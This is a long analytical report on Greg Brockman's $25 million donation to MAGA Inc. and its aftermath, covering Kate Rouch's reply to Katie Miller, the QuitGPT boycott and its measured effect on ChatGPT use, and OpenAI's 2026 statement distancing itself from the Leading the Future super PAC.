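Both figures can be right. In 2016 an individual could give a candidate up to $2,700 per election, with the primary and general elections counted separately. A supporter who gave the maximum for both would have given $5,400 in total, with no single contribution above $2,700. This is the most likely explanation, but it is based on the contribution limits, not on a record of a second payment. Even if Brockman gave Clinton $5,400, his half of the MAGA Inc. gift was more than 2,300 times as large.

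Brockman's move from Clinton to Trump resembles Altman's. Altman was once a registered Democrat and gave six-figure sums to support Biden in 2020. After Trump won in 2024, he gave $1 million to the inaugural fund. A week before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, another company Altman co-founded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc. Greg and Anna Brockman together later gave MAGA Inc. five times as much.

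### The New Year's Eve post

Brockman discussed the donations on X on December 31, 2025, one day before MAGA Inc.'s filing revealed his gift. He wrote that he and Anna had begun "getting involved politically, including through political contributions." He argued that the United States "must work closely with builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs" so that AI develops responsibly there and the country stays competitive. When NOTUS later asked about the gifts, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to this post.

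Brockman probably timed the post deliberately. NBC News confirmed that the December special election had brought MAGA Inc.'s filing forward, and a donor of this size had good reason to know when his name would appear. The post let him explain the donation before reporters offered their own explanations. The Decoder overlooked the post, reporting in *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* that he had not commented on his support for Trump.

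The reasons NOTUS quoted from the post concern AI policy. They explain a donation to Leading the Future very well, but they explain one to MAGA Inc. less well, because that committee exists to support Trump on everything, including immigration, taxes and tariffs. Brockman's remarks at the September dinner come closer to explaining why he gave to that committee. He thought Trump had embraced AI when his administration could have treated it with suspicion, and he wanted to thank the administration.

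### Did the Brockmans want favors?

Abram Brown, who edited the profile of the couple, wrote in The Information that the donations "mostly seem like an opportunistic bid to win favor" with Trump, and that Brockman had apparently never held strong political beliefs. AlterNet called MAGA Inc.'s fundraising an apparent "pay-to-play scheme." OpenAI had a great deal at stake in Washington. *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor* cites the company's large spending on data centers, AI's likely effects on jobs, and the light regulation from which OpenAI had benefited so far.

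Some of MAGA Inc.'s other donors have received things of value from Trump, which makes the suspicion reasonable. Benjamin Landa, a nursing home operator, gave $5 million in August 2025, and Trump later nominated him as ambassador to Hungary. Elizabeth Fago gave $1 million, and weeks later Trump pardoned her son, Paul Walczak, who had pleaded guilty to tax crimes. Walczak's pardon application mentioned his mother's political donations. The Brennan Center, which collected these cases, lists no personal reward for the Brockmans and notes only that the AI industry has favored Trump's position on AI policy.

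The state of MAGA Inc.'s finances also supports the critics' case. A donor who mainly wanted to win elections could have found committees that needed the $25 million more than MAGA Inc. did. A defender could answer that the midterms were coming and that a Republican Congress might pass the preemption law the industry wanted. That is a fair reply, but the same goal would also have been a reason to give the money to the party's congressional super PACs.

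Decent evidence suggests that Brockman was not only buying favor. NOTUS reported that he had argued for minimal regulation before he became a donor, so he did not invent his support for Trump's AI policy when he began giving. He was also at Trump's table on September 4, before he and Anna gave to MAGA Inc., which suggests that his position at OpenAI was enough to get him invited. On the day he gave to MAGA Inc., he gave the same amount to Leading the Future, an unlikely choice for someone who cared only about pleasing Trump, since the group supports Democrats as well as Republicans and, according to NBC News, frustrated some White House officials.

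The Information reported that in the fall of 2025 the Brockmans attended the Kennedy Center Honors and three White House dinners, including one in November for the Saudi crown prince. These events don't settle the matter either, since both donors and the heads of important technology companies get invitations like these, and Altman was also on the September guest list.

Brockman's account and the critics' account are more compatible than they sound. An executive can sincerely believe that light regulation is good for the country, know that it is good for his company, and expect a president who values loyalty to remember a large gift. The amounts look more like a political strategy than thanks. OpenAI spent $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024. Its president and his wife gave nearly 28 times that in one day, to one committee that could reward or punish lawmakers over AI and another whose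 funding could please Trump. The Information reported that the donations surprised some people close to Brockman. Their surprise suggests that he had not spent years wanting to support a Republican president.

There is no direct evidence for the critics' stronger claim, that the Brockmans expected something specific in return. The filings show who paid, how much and when, but nobody has produced a promise or a request. A gift in September could not have bought the policies Trump had adopted by July. His order against state AI laws came later, in December, but he had backed a bill containing a ban on those laws months before the Brockmans donated.

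## The policy hire and Kate Rouch's reply, January 2026

The Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. had been public for less than two weeks when Ann O'Leary's law firm announced that she had left for OpenAI. Katie Miller then called OpenAI "Woke AI" over the hire, and Elon Musk joined in. Nine days after the law firm's announcement, The Decoder reported that Kate Rouch had cited the gift to defend the company.

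### O'Leary's appointment

Jenner & Block's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026) announced the hire on Tuesday, January 13, 2026. O'Leary had joined the firm in 2021 to launch its San Francisco office, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026), and she co-chaired its practice in government controversies and public policy litigation. The firm's managing partners said they were proud that "a client of the firm" had recognized her talents. OpenAI was therefore already a client, and may have known O'Leary as a lawyer before hiring her.

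Before she joined the firm, she had spent much of her career working for Democrats. She advised Bill Clinton's White House on domestic policy and was Hillary Clinton's legislative director in the Senate, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Rising Big Tech Giant Taps Ex-Newsom, Hillary Advisor*. In 2016 she was a senior policy adviser to Hillary Clinton's campaign against Trump. She also helped run the Clinton-Kaine Transition Project, which prepared for a Clinton presidency, according to her Mount Holyoke College biography, *Ann M. O'Leary '93*. Newsom made her his first chief of staff after he was elected governor of California in 2018. She held that job through the first year of the COVID pandemic and resigned in December 2020.

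O'Leary's title, vice president of global policy, was not new, although Jenner & Block called her post "newly created." Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Names Political Veteran Lehane as Head of Global Policy* reported that OpenAI gave Chris Lehane the same title in 2024. By January 2026 he was chief global affairs officer. OpenAI may have split his old duties or added to them. Both people known to have held the title had worked for a Clinton, which helps Miller's case.

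OpenAI had ordinary business reasons to want O'Leary. The company is based in San Francisco, California was one of the states writing AI laws, and Newsom was still governor and would sign or veto them. Few people know how that office works better than O'Leary, his first chief of staff. The law firm's announcement stressed her experience in federal, state and local government. OpenAI could have valued that experience without sharing her politics, much as companies hire former Republican officials when Republicans hold power.

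### The posts on X

Miller replied to the announcement on X, "Why are all their senior leaders anti-Trump liberals?" Musk answered her, "WokeGPT." The Daily Caller News Foundation asked OpenAI for comment and got no response.

Miller had asked about people, but Musk's joke shifted the subject to OpenAI's GPT models. Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" also concerned what models produce, not whom a company hires. In *WOKE AI*, a report for the conservative site The Post Millennial, Daviscourt combined the two complaints by presenting O'Leary's appointment alongside the charge that ChatGPT is reluctant to write favorably about conservative figures. She offered no evidence that O'Leary's job involved the chatbot.

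Miller had also complained about ChatGPT before OpenAI hired O'Leary. On January 7, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis. An X user shared screenshots in which ChatGPT said the agent who pulled the trigger was responsible. Miller responded that "ChatGPT is dangerously woke," The Daily Beast reported. O'Leary's appointment gave her a second reason to attack the company.

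Rouch's reply addressed only the complaint about people. She described herself as a "long time Republican married to a cattle rancher" and said she lived in Nevada. She then cited the $25 million donation from Greg Brockman and his wife, and concluded that "it is not true that all OAI execs are anti-Trump liberals."

The exact day of Rouch's reply is uncertain, but it came between January 13 and January 22, when The Decoder reported it. Daviscourt's article described Miller's and Musk's posts but not Rouch's, and it called the hire "the Tuesday announcement," a phrase reporters normally use within the same week. Miller and Musk therefore probably posted in the week of January 13, and Rouch probably replied that week or early the next. A copy of the Daily Caller News Foundation story that another site published on January 22 also did not mention Rouch, but its text could have been several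 days old.

Rouch said the money had gone to "MAGA," a political movement, but she meant the committee MAGA Inc. On January 2, Bloomberg Government had reported the Brockmans' $25 million gift to that committee. The amount alone would not identify the recipient, because the couple also gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025. But that group is bipartisan, so a gift to it would have been a poor answer to Miller. Rouch's shorthand also made the donation sound broader than it was, like an endorsement of the whole movement.

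### Were they all anti-Trump liberals?

Miller phrased her charge as a question, but it rests on the assumption that every senior leader at OpenAI is an anti-Trump liberal. One exception is enough to make that false, even an executive who holds liberal views on most things but supports Trump.

Brockman is one such exception. He gave to Clinton in 2016 and may still agree with Democrats on many issues, but he personally gave $12.5 million to the main super PAC supporting Trump. Even if he did it purely to help OpenAI, it is hard to call him anti-Trump in a way that would matter to the White House. Rouch is another if her account of herself is accurate, and there is no reason to doubt it. She was OpenAI's chief marketing officer until April 2026, when she stepped down to focus on her recovery from cancer.

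So Rouch was right, and Miller's claim was wrong as she worded it. Daviscourt's paraphrase, in which Miller asked why OpenAI's leaders appear to be "predominantly" anti-Trump liberals, was easier to defend. A claim about most of the leaders could still be true despite two exceptions, or even several, and testing it requires looking at the others.

| Leader | Position in January 2026 | Public evidence of their politics |
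|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Longtime Democratic donor who broke with the party in 2025; gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund |
| Greg Brockman | President | Gave to Clinton in 2016 and $12.5 million to MAGA Inc. in 2025 |
| Brad Lightcap | Chief operating officer | Gave $3,500 in 2025 to the campaign of Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman |
| Chris Lehane | Chief global affairs officer | Worked in Bill Clinton's White House |
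| Ann O'Leary | Vice president of global policy | Worked for both Clintons and for Newsom |
| Kate Rouch | Chief marketing officer | Describes herself as a longtime Republican |

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting* reported Lightcap's donation and found that only a handful of OpenAI executives gave to campaigns in 2025. Most gave a few thousand dollars, and the money went to both parties. Altman's largest contributions that year were $7,000 to a fund supporting Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, and $6,600 to the state's Democratic Party. He also gave to two Republicans with influence over preemption. Donations of this size are weak evidence of a person's convictions, since executives often give to lawmakers whose committees affect their business.

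O'Leary fits Miller's description best, because she worked to defeat Trump in 2016. Lehane's career fits the "liberal" half, but his work for OpenAI is harder to reconcile with the "anti-Trump" half. In March 2025 he was at the White House to discuss the company's priorities, which included preemption of state AI laws and more government use of AI, according to an Axios report that the Revolving Door Project cites. Under him, OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from just under $1.8 million in 2024 to nearly $3 million in 2025. His Democratic past did not stop him from working with Trump's officials, though this doesn't show how he votes, since a lobbyist can dislike a president and still need his help.

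Lehane was courting both parties while Rouch and Miller were arguing. On January 19 he published a set of proposals for midterm candidates, including free access to basic AI tools and a national tracker of the productivity gains from technology. *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections* (Jones, 2026) reported that he addressed candidates on both sides and urged them to stop sorting themselves into accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and doomers, who expect it to end in catastrophe. A public quarrel over which party OpenAI's leaders belonged to was unwelcome for a company appealing to both.

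On this evidence, two of the six leaders, O'Leary and Lehane, have had careers in Democratic politics, and two, Brockman and Rouch, have openly sided with Republicans. Altman has moved from one party toward the other, and Lightcap's single donation is too little to classify him. Anti-Trump liberals are not a majority of these six, but the six are only the leaders whose jobs, donations or posts have left a public record. Axios named four other senior executives in its account of the April 2026 reshuffle: Fidji Simo, Jason Kwon, Sarah Friar and Denise Dresser. In the reported exchange, neither Miller nor Rouch offered evidence about any of them. The claim that most of OpenAI's leaders are anti-Trump liberals is therefore unproven, and Rouch's reply did not refute it.

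The complaint would have been much stronger if it had been limited to the top known posts in OpenAI's policy operation. In January 2026 two people with long Democratic careers held those posts, and Rouch did not dispute that. A conservative could reasonably worry about whom they would listen to when a state legislature or a future Democratic White House proposed rules. The company's later hiring reduced this worry but did not remove it. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had recruited Ball, who had helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policies. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) listed both a Republican policy veteran from Georgia and a daughter of the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer among its hires in September.

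### Who gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund

Altman is the most important case because he runs the company. The best-known evidence about him is a $1 million gift to Trump's January 2025 inaugural fund, which some accounts have credited to OpenAI.

The confusion over who donated goes back to the first reports. Associated Press' *Sam Altman says Trump will 'lead our country'* (2024) appeared in Fortune under a headline attributing the donation to OpenAI. The article itself reported that Altman was planning "a $1 million personal donation," and that an OpenAI spokesperson had confirmed it. Meta had announced a donation of the same size the day before, and Amazon also said it would give $1 million, so a hurried reader could easily have assumed OpenAI was a corporate donor too.

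Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Michael Bennet, wrote to Altman in January 2025 about what they saw as an effort by technology companies and their leaders to influence the incoming administration. They called his donation to Trump's inaugural fund personal but asked questions that assumed OpenAI had a part in the decision. Altman posted the letter on X on January 17. He wrote that he was confused by the questions "given that my company did not make a decision," according to the Washington Examiner. He also joked that nobody had sent him such a letter when he gave to Democrats, The Hill reported in *Sam Altman claps back at Senate inquiry into Trump inaugural fund donation*.

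The inaugural committee's filing supports him. When the committee disclosed its donors to the FEC in April 2025, Al Arabiya's *Trump inauguration raised record $239 million* (2025) reported that Altman had donated $1 million, and KVIA listed him among those who had made personal gifts of that size. The money came from Altman, not OpenAI, though the company's press office spoke about the gift more than once. Axios' *OpenAI's Altman responds to Dem letter demanding he explain Trump donation* (2025) reported that a company spokesperson answered questions about the senators' letter by saying that "Sam believes that President Trump will lead our country during a pivotal moment."

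The gift is weak evidence of what Altman believes. He announced it after Trump had won, so it could not help elect him, and it made up less than half of one percent of the fund. Altman's own statements are better evidence. In 2016 he accused Trump of promoting "casual racism, misogyny, and conspiracy theories." In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that he had recently written on X that watching Trump more carefully "has really changed my perspective on him." That July he described himself as politically homeless and criticized the Democratic Party. Fortune (2025) compared his complaint to that of other technology leaders who had come to see the party as hostile to innovation and wealth creation.

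Skeptics may discount Altman's first statement because he had strong business reasons to praise a new president. His break with the Democrats is harder to dismiss, because he could have stayed on good terms with Trump without it. He still gave money to Democrats in 2025, so he had not become a Republican, but "anti-Trump liberal" was out of date by the time Miller used it to describe him.

The Decoder's account of Rouch's reply does not mention the inaugural gift, which she could also have cited. The Brockmans' donation was newer and twenty-five times as large. It also went to a committee that exists to support Trump, whereas companies and individuals of many political views help pay for inaugurations.

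### A personal gift in a company's defense

Altman had told the senators, in effect, that they should not hold OpenAI responsible for what he did with his own money. But a year later, Kate Rouch, one of his executives, cited the Brockmans' personal donation to MAGA Inc. to answer an attack on the company.

There is a good case that Rouch did nothing wrong. Miller had made a false statement about the politics of OpenAI's leaders, and only facts about their politics could correct it. Rouch revealed nothing private, since the donation was on the public record and on New Year's Eve Brockman himself had written about his political giving. She named the couple as the donors and did not claim that OpenAI had donated or that it supported Trump. Miller had also treated O'Leary's years with Clinton and Newsom as evidence about the company's leadership, so it would be odd to fault Rouch for citing Brockman's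 gift to MAGA Inc. in reply.

One argument against Rouch's post is that she was in charge of OpenAI's public image, which Miller had attacked. Most people will take a chief marketing officer's public answer to such an attack as the company's, even if she writes partly about her own life. It is not publicly known whether Brockman or anyone else at OpenAI approved the post.

To disprove "all," Rouch needed only one executive who was not an anti-Trump liberal, and she had already offered herself. Lightcap's $3,500 to a Republican congressman could have served as a second example without tying the company to Trump. The size of the $25 million donation mattered because of who was likely to be reading. Miller is married to the White House deputy chief of staff, and many of her followers support Trump. Rouch was in effect using a very large gift to his super PAC to signal to them that OpenAI had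 friends of the president at the top.

This objection is the more persuasive of the two, although it doesn't make her statement less true. OpenAI got some use out of the gift when its marketing chief mentioned it, though that did not make the company the donor. Once an officer has cited an executive's donation to help the company, the company will find it harder to ask people to ignore that donation when it becomes a liability. OpenAI made roughly that request in June 2026, when it said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that employees who take part in politics "speak for themselves and not OpenAI."

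Rouch could have given a safer answer by saying that OpenAI's executives hold a range of political views and that she was a Republican herself, without mentioning Brockman's donation. That would have corrected Miller just as well, but it would probably have impressed Miller's audience less, since one marketing executive's party loyalty is easy to dismiss.

The Decoder took Rouch to be reaffirming that some OpenAI executives support Trump, and put both her title and the "$25 million MAGA donation" in its headline. Miller kept criticizing OpenAI and its competitors, and by March she had returned to attacking what their chatbots say. On March 20, 2026, two months after Rouch's reply, Miller wrote on X that Grok was the only AI built to be "maximally truth-seeking" and that the others "are programmed to be your woke overlord." The post appears in Clay & Buck's *Katie Miller and Clay Discuss the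 Impact of AI*, a page from a conservative radio show.

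## Boycott and dissent over the donation, January to April 2026

By the end of January, people on the left were citing the Brockmans' $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. as a reason to stop using ChatGPT. Kate Rouch had earlier cited the gift to persuade conservatives that OpenAI's leaders were not all anti-Trump liberals. MAGA Inc.'s filing had been public since the start of the month. The new development was that federal officers in Minneapolis had killed Renee Good and then Alex Pretti during Trump's immigration crackdown.

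*OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor* (Field, 2026), published in The Verge, reported that online discussion of the gift revived after Pretti's death. Greg Brockman had praised Trump's approach to AI, but by late January his critics were connecting him with Trump's immigration enforcement.

### Criticism inside OpenAI

Some of the critics worked at OpenAI. WIRED quoted a researcher there who would not be named, and Aidan Clark, a vice president of research, dissented in a public post after Pretti's death. Clark's post carries more weight than the anonymous remark because he outranked most of the staff and had to go on working with Brockman. Field also found that several OpenAI employees had signed an industry letter asking chief executives to cancel all contracts with ICE and condemn its actions, though signing it was not the same as objecting to the donation.

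This is evidence of discontent but not of a revolt. The organizers of QuitGPT, the boycott that grew out of the donation, later mentioned "some big employee resignations" since its launch, but they did not name anyone or link any departure to the donation.

Brockman told WIRED that he saw his donations as serving the broader mission of AI benefiting people, according to Everything PR News' *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026). OpenAI did not immediately respond to Field's request for comment. It has since said that employees' political donations are personal and that the company has never donated to a super PAC.

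Brockman justified the gift by citing a mission that is also OpenAI's, while OpenAI described the gift as unrelated to the company. Both accounts can be literally true, since a person can support his employer's mission with his own money. Still, users who heard Brockman's explanation had some reason to connect the donation to OpenAI.

### What QuitGPT argued

The QuitGPT boycott began in early February 2026. "The spark was really the Greg Brockman donation," its organizers said in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information. They told friends about the gift, found that most were willing to switch chatbots, and put up an Instagram post that got 20 million views.

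On its website, QuitGPT also accused OpenAI of harming users' mental health, preparing to put advertisements in ChatGPT and supplying the model behind an ICE tool for screening résumés. But its only condition for ending the boycott was that OpenAI's executives commit to stop all donations to Trump, to Republicans and to "their Big Tech SuperPAC," meaning Leading the Future.

OpenAI could hardly have accepted this demand, because promising that its executives would never again give to Republicans, without promising the same about Democrats, would have proved Katie Miller's point. The organizers' later version, in the Psst.org interview, was easier to defend. It dropped the reference to Republicans and asked for an end to donations to Trump and to the industry's super PACs. It also added a demand that OpenAI refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous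 weapons.

The site handled some figures more carefully than others. It noted that Crypto.com had given MAGA Inc. more than the Brockmans over the whole of 2025. But it also claimed that OpenAI "gave Trump 26x more than any other major AI company," a figure that adds the Brockmans' $25 million to Altman's $1 million inaugural gift and treats both as the company's. If Musk's $5 million gift to MAGA Inc. in June 2025 is likewise counted as xAI's, the ratio falls to about five, even without his spending on the 2024 campaign. The site also called OpenAI the top spender behind Leading the Future, though the money was the Brockmans', and Andreessen Horowitz had given as much.

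Saying that Brockman donated in a "personal capacity" is a weaker reply to a boycott than to a campaign finance complaint. Campaign finance law depends on whose money was donated, but customers may also care who gets rich from their subscriptions, and Brockman is a co-founder of OpenAI. However, a boycott meant to punish him also hurts employees who disagreed with him, including those who signed the ICE letter.

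### How many people joined, and how many canceled

WIRED reported in February that 700,000 people had joined. The total then rose quickly, but what it included kept changing.

| When (2026) | Number claimed | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 700,000 | People who shared the campaign on social media or joined on its website |
| Early March | 2.5 million | People who canceled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of their boycott |
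| Spring | 4.5 million | People who joined through social media or the petition |
| June | 4 million | Website signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data" |

The definition in the first row comes from a footnote on QuitGPT's site, and the early March figure comes from FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* took the June figure, the latest available, from the campaign's website. That figure is lower than the one the organizers gave Psst.org in the spring, so these are round estimates rather than a running tally. A person who shared a post and then signed the petition could also be counted twice.

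None of these totals measures cancellations. Psst.org's introduction to its interview wrongly credited the campaign with getting over four million people to cancel subscriptions. In the interview, the organizers estimated that they had directly caused a little over 200,000 cancellations, a figure Psst.org did not verify. In March, MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* had quoted the campaign's website as claiming 1.5 million canceled paid plans, more than seven times as many. The lower figure is more believable, if only because a campaign has little reason to understate its own success.

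If the 200,000 figure is right, the loss to OpenAI is small. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* put the number of paying subscribers at roughly 50 million, so 200,000 would be 0.4 percent of them. At $20 a month each, the lost subscriptions would be worth $48 million a year, or about 0.2 percent of OpenAI's $25 billion in annualized revenue at the end of February. The organizers' claim to have cut OpenAI's "market cap" by $1.5 billion must be their own calculation, because OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so their departure would cost the company little immediate revenue.

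### The Pentagon deal

On Friday, February 27, the Defense Department cut off Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal and described its limits in similar terms. The following week, Altman admitted that the rush had looked "opportunistic and sloppy," as Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked 'Sloppy'* (2026) reported.

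Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, has the best data on that weekend. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent from Friday to Saturday. From February 28 to March 3, they averaged 200 percent more than in the previous 30 days.

The baseline ran from January 28 to February 27, covering nearly all of the weeks in which QuitGPT campaigned mainly on the donation and signed up its first 700,000 people. Uninstalls then tripled from that level within days of the defense news. The baseline could hide a slow loss of users in February, but Lee's figures show no jump from the donation comparable to the one after the Pentagon deal. ChatGPT's US downloads grew by an average of 2 percent a day during those 30 days.

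Even the jump was small relative to ChatGPT's size. Its daily US users fell 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, but were then only 2 percent below the previous week's level, and worldwide use rose on Monday. Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's.

Claude nevertheless reached first place in Apple's US app store that Saturday. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that some people leaving ChatGPT cited Brockman's gift along with the defense deal. People who already thought OpenAI's president was buying favor with Trump would readily see the contract as what the gift had bought. But Axios offered no evidence of a link, and OpenAI had held a $200 million Pentagon award since June 2025, before the Brockmans gave anything.

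The Pentagon deal changed what the boycott was about. The boycott already had 700,000 participants two weeks before the deal, so OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, was wrong to attribute all 1.5 million participants claimed by March 1 to anger over it. But the roughly three dozen people who protested outside OpenAI's headquarters on March 3 chanted about robot wars and surveillance. The protesters interviewed in Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* brought up data centers, billionaires, human extinction and the government's treatment of Anthropic. None of those quoted mentioned the donation.

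The donation started QuitGPT and brought it a large online following, but the Pentagon deal accounts for most of the sudden, measurable departures from ChatGPT.

### Subscriptions and market share after March

ChatGPT uninstalls were 413 percent above the previous year's level in March and still 132 percent above it in April, according to Sensor Tower figures reported in Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because ChatGPT had gained many users in that year. The smaller increase in April suggests that the anger was fading.

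Apptopia, another app-data firm, tracks each chatbot's share of daily US users among the seven biggest apps. The table combines Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), published in March, with its April and May editions.

| Month | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 57% | Not given |
| January 2026 | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| February 2026 | 42% | Nearly 4% |
| March 2026 | 38.7% | 10% |
| April 2026 | 38.1% | 13.1% |

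ChatGPT was losing more than two points a month before QuitGPT existed, mostly to Google's Gemini. It lost 3.3 points in both February and March, about a point a month more than before. The boycott could explain the extra point in February, when the donation was the campaign's main theme. But Claude had been climbing since late January, and Apptopia credited its rise largely to a better product and to advertising for the app, "not necessarily consumer support in the face of government scrutiny." EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*, which uses card data, also points to several causes. It places the steepest rise in Claude's new paying users between late January and the end of February, and lists product launches and viral marketing alongside the Pentagon dispute.

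Data on paid subscriptions come closest to a direct test of the cancellation campaign. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT on December 31, 2025, the day before the MAGA Inc. filing came out. Six months later, 80.4 percent of the 40,857 who had not also been paying for Claude were still subscribed to ChatGPT, compared with 72.5 percent of the 2,439 who had been paying for both.

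About a fifth of the larger group had therefore left. YipitData gives no figure for an earlier six months to compare this with, and people often drop subscriptions because of price or boredom. The panel may also miss some cancellations. OpenAI could use its own records to show whether that share is unusually high, but it has published no cancellation data in response to the boycott.

### How long such boycotts last

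Scott Galloway, a marketing professor who refocused his own unsubscribe campaign on ChatGPT, told Fortune (2026) that he had been studying economic strikes seriously and that "most don't work." The historian Rutger Bregman was more hopeful. He argued that the best boycotts are narrow and easy, and in a post quoted in *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* he compared QuitGPT to the Montgomery bus boycott, which targeted one company in one city. QuitGPT was easy to join, but it lacked the Montgomery boycott's leverage, because the bus company depended on the riders who stayed away and OpenAI could do without 200,000 subscribers.

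Goya Foods is one precedent for a boycott over a company leader's politics. Calls for a boycott spread widely after its chief executive praised Trump in July 2020. In their 2023 paper *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that Goya's sales rose by 22 percent as Trump's supporters bought its products in solidarity. The increase was gone within three weeks. The researchers could detect no boycott effect even in heavily Democratic counties.

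Tesla fared much worse. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, a 2025 working paper by Kenneth Gillingham and three colleagues at Yale, estimates that without Elon Musk's politics, Tesla would have sold between 1 million and 1.26 million more cars in the United States from October 2022 to April 2025. The estimate is based on vehicle registrations by county.

Brockman's case looks more like Goya's than Musk's in one important way. He made his gift on one day and few ChatGPT users knew his name, whereas Musk gave people a new reason to be angry almost every week. So anger over the donation alone would probably have faded within a month or so, but the Pentagon deal revived it around then.

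Canceling a subscription, however, takes one decision, while a shopper who avoids Goya has to decide again on every trip to the store. The few who canceled ChatGPT may therefore have stayed away longer than Goya's critics did. Many others kept ChatGPT and added a rival. In its July data, Apptopia found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent only 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. ChatGPT had passed a billion monthly app users by June, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

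## OpenAI separates itself from its president's giving, May to October 2026

Too few customers canceled ChatGPT over Greg Brockman's politics to do OpenAI much harm. Its own researchers were harder to ignore, and by May 2026 some were complaining to management about the Brockmans' other $25 million gift, to Leading the Future.

That gift was more directly related to their work than the one to MAGA Inc. Leading the Future was spending heavily against Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember running for Congress. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. Some OpenAI safety researchers wanted laws like that, and their company's president was helping to pay for the campaign against him.

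### Staff questions in May

At a meeting that month, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, citing one unnamed employee, described the meeting as tense. The account is believable because other employees soon criticized Leading the Future under their own names.

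Employees also objected to OpenAI's own lobbying for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. In the weeks that followed, the company dropped its support for that bill and endorsed a much stricter one, SB 315.

Lehane had begun to distance OpenAI from the super PAC in interviews. He told one outlet that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics," and told WIRED he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way." Brockman said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

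On May 28, Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, supported the stronger Illinois bill but criticized its requirement that outside auditors examine the most advanced models. The same day, Brockman denied that OpenAI was funding Leading the Future, Gizmodo reported. He said the money came from him and his wife.

### The June 1 statement

OpenAI published its position in a post four days later. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the post for employees that day. The company therefore had its own staff in mind as well as the public.

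OpenAI wrote that it had not donated to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. It also had no employee-funded political action committee of the kind many companies use to give money to candidates. It promised to be transparent if any of this changed. It said employees could take part in politics "in their personal capacities," for example by donating or "providing advice."

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it did not direct Leading the Future's activities or "have visibility into their operations," and that the Brockmans had dealt with the group only in a personal capacity. It added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." OpenAI asked people to judge its policy views by its public statements and actions. It also criticized astroturfing, meaning paid campaigns that pose as grassroots ones.

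The claim about super PACs is the easiest to check, because a gift in OpenAI's name would appear in their filings. OpenAI's list did not mention nonprofits such as Build American AI, which do not have to disclose who funds them. A company spokesperson said separately that OpenAI had "not provided funding or any support to" either group, but the public has no filing that would confirm this for the nonprofit.

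OpenAI also wrote about Leading the Future in the present tense. Its June 2026 post said that the company "does not direct" the group, but did not say whether OpenAI had helped set it up in 2025.

Several employees were pleased anyway. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, pointed out that OpenAI's people could now show the post to congressional staff. His comment suggests that the gift had created a practical problem, since lawmakers' aides might mistake the super PAC's positions for the company's.

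### Lehane's part in creating Leading the Future

The post did not mention Lehane. Transformer reported that he was one of several people who advised on creating Leading the Future, its affiliated super PACs and Build American AI. People in AI policy circles also think he picked Josh Vlasto to run the super PAC with Zac Moffatt. This is hearsay, but neither organization denied it when Transformer asked them. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up last year" and is not currently involved.

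OpenAI could say that this was personal too, since it had listed "providing advice" among the things employees do for themselves. That argument is weaker for advice than for money, because OpenAI employs Lehane to provide political strategy on AI. It is hard to see how he could advise a new AI super PAC without drawing on his job or considering his employer's interests.

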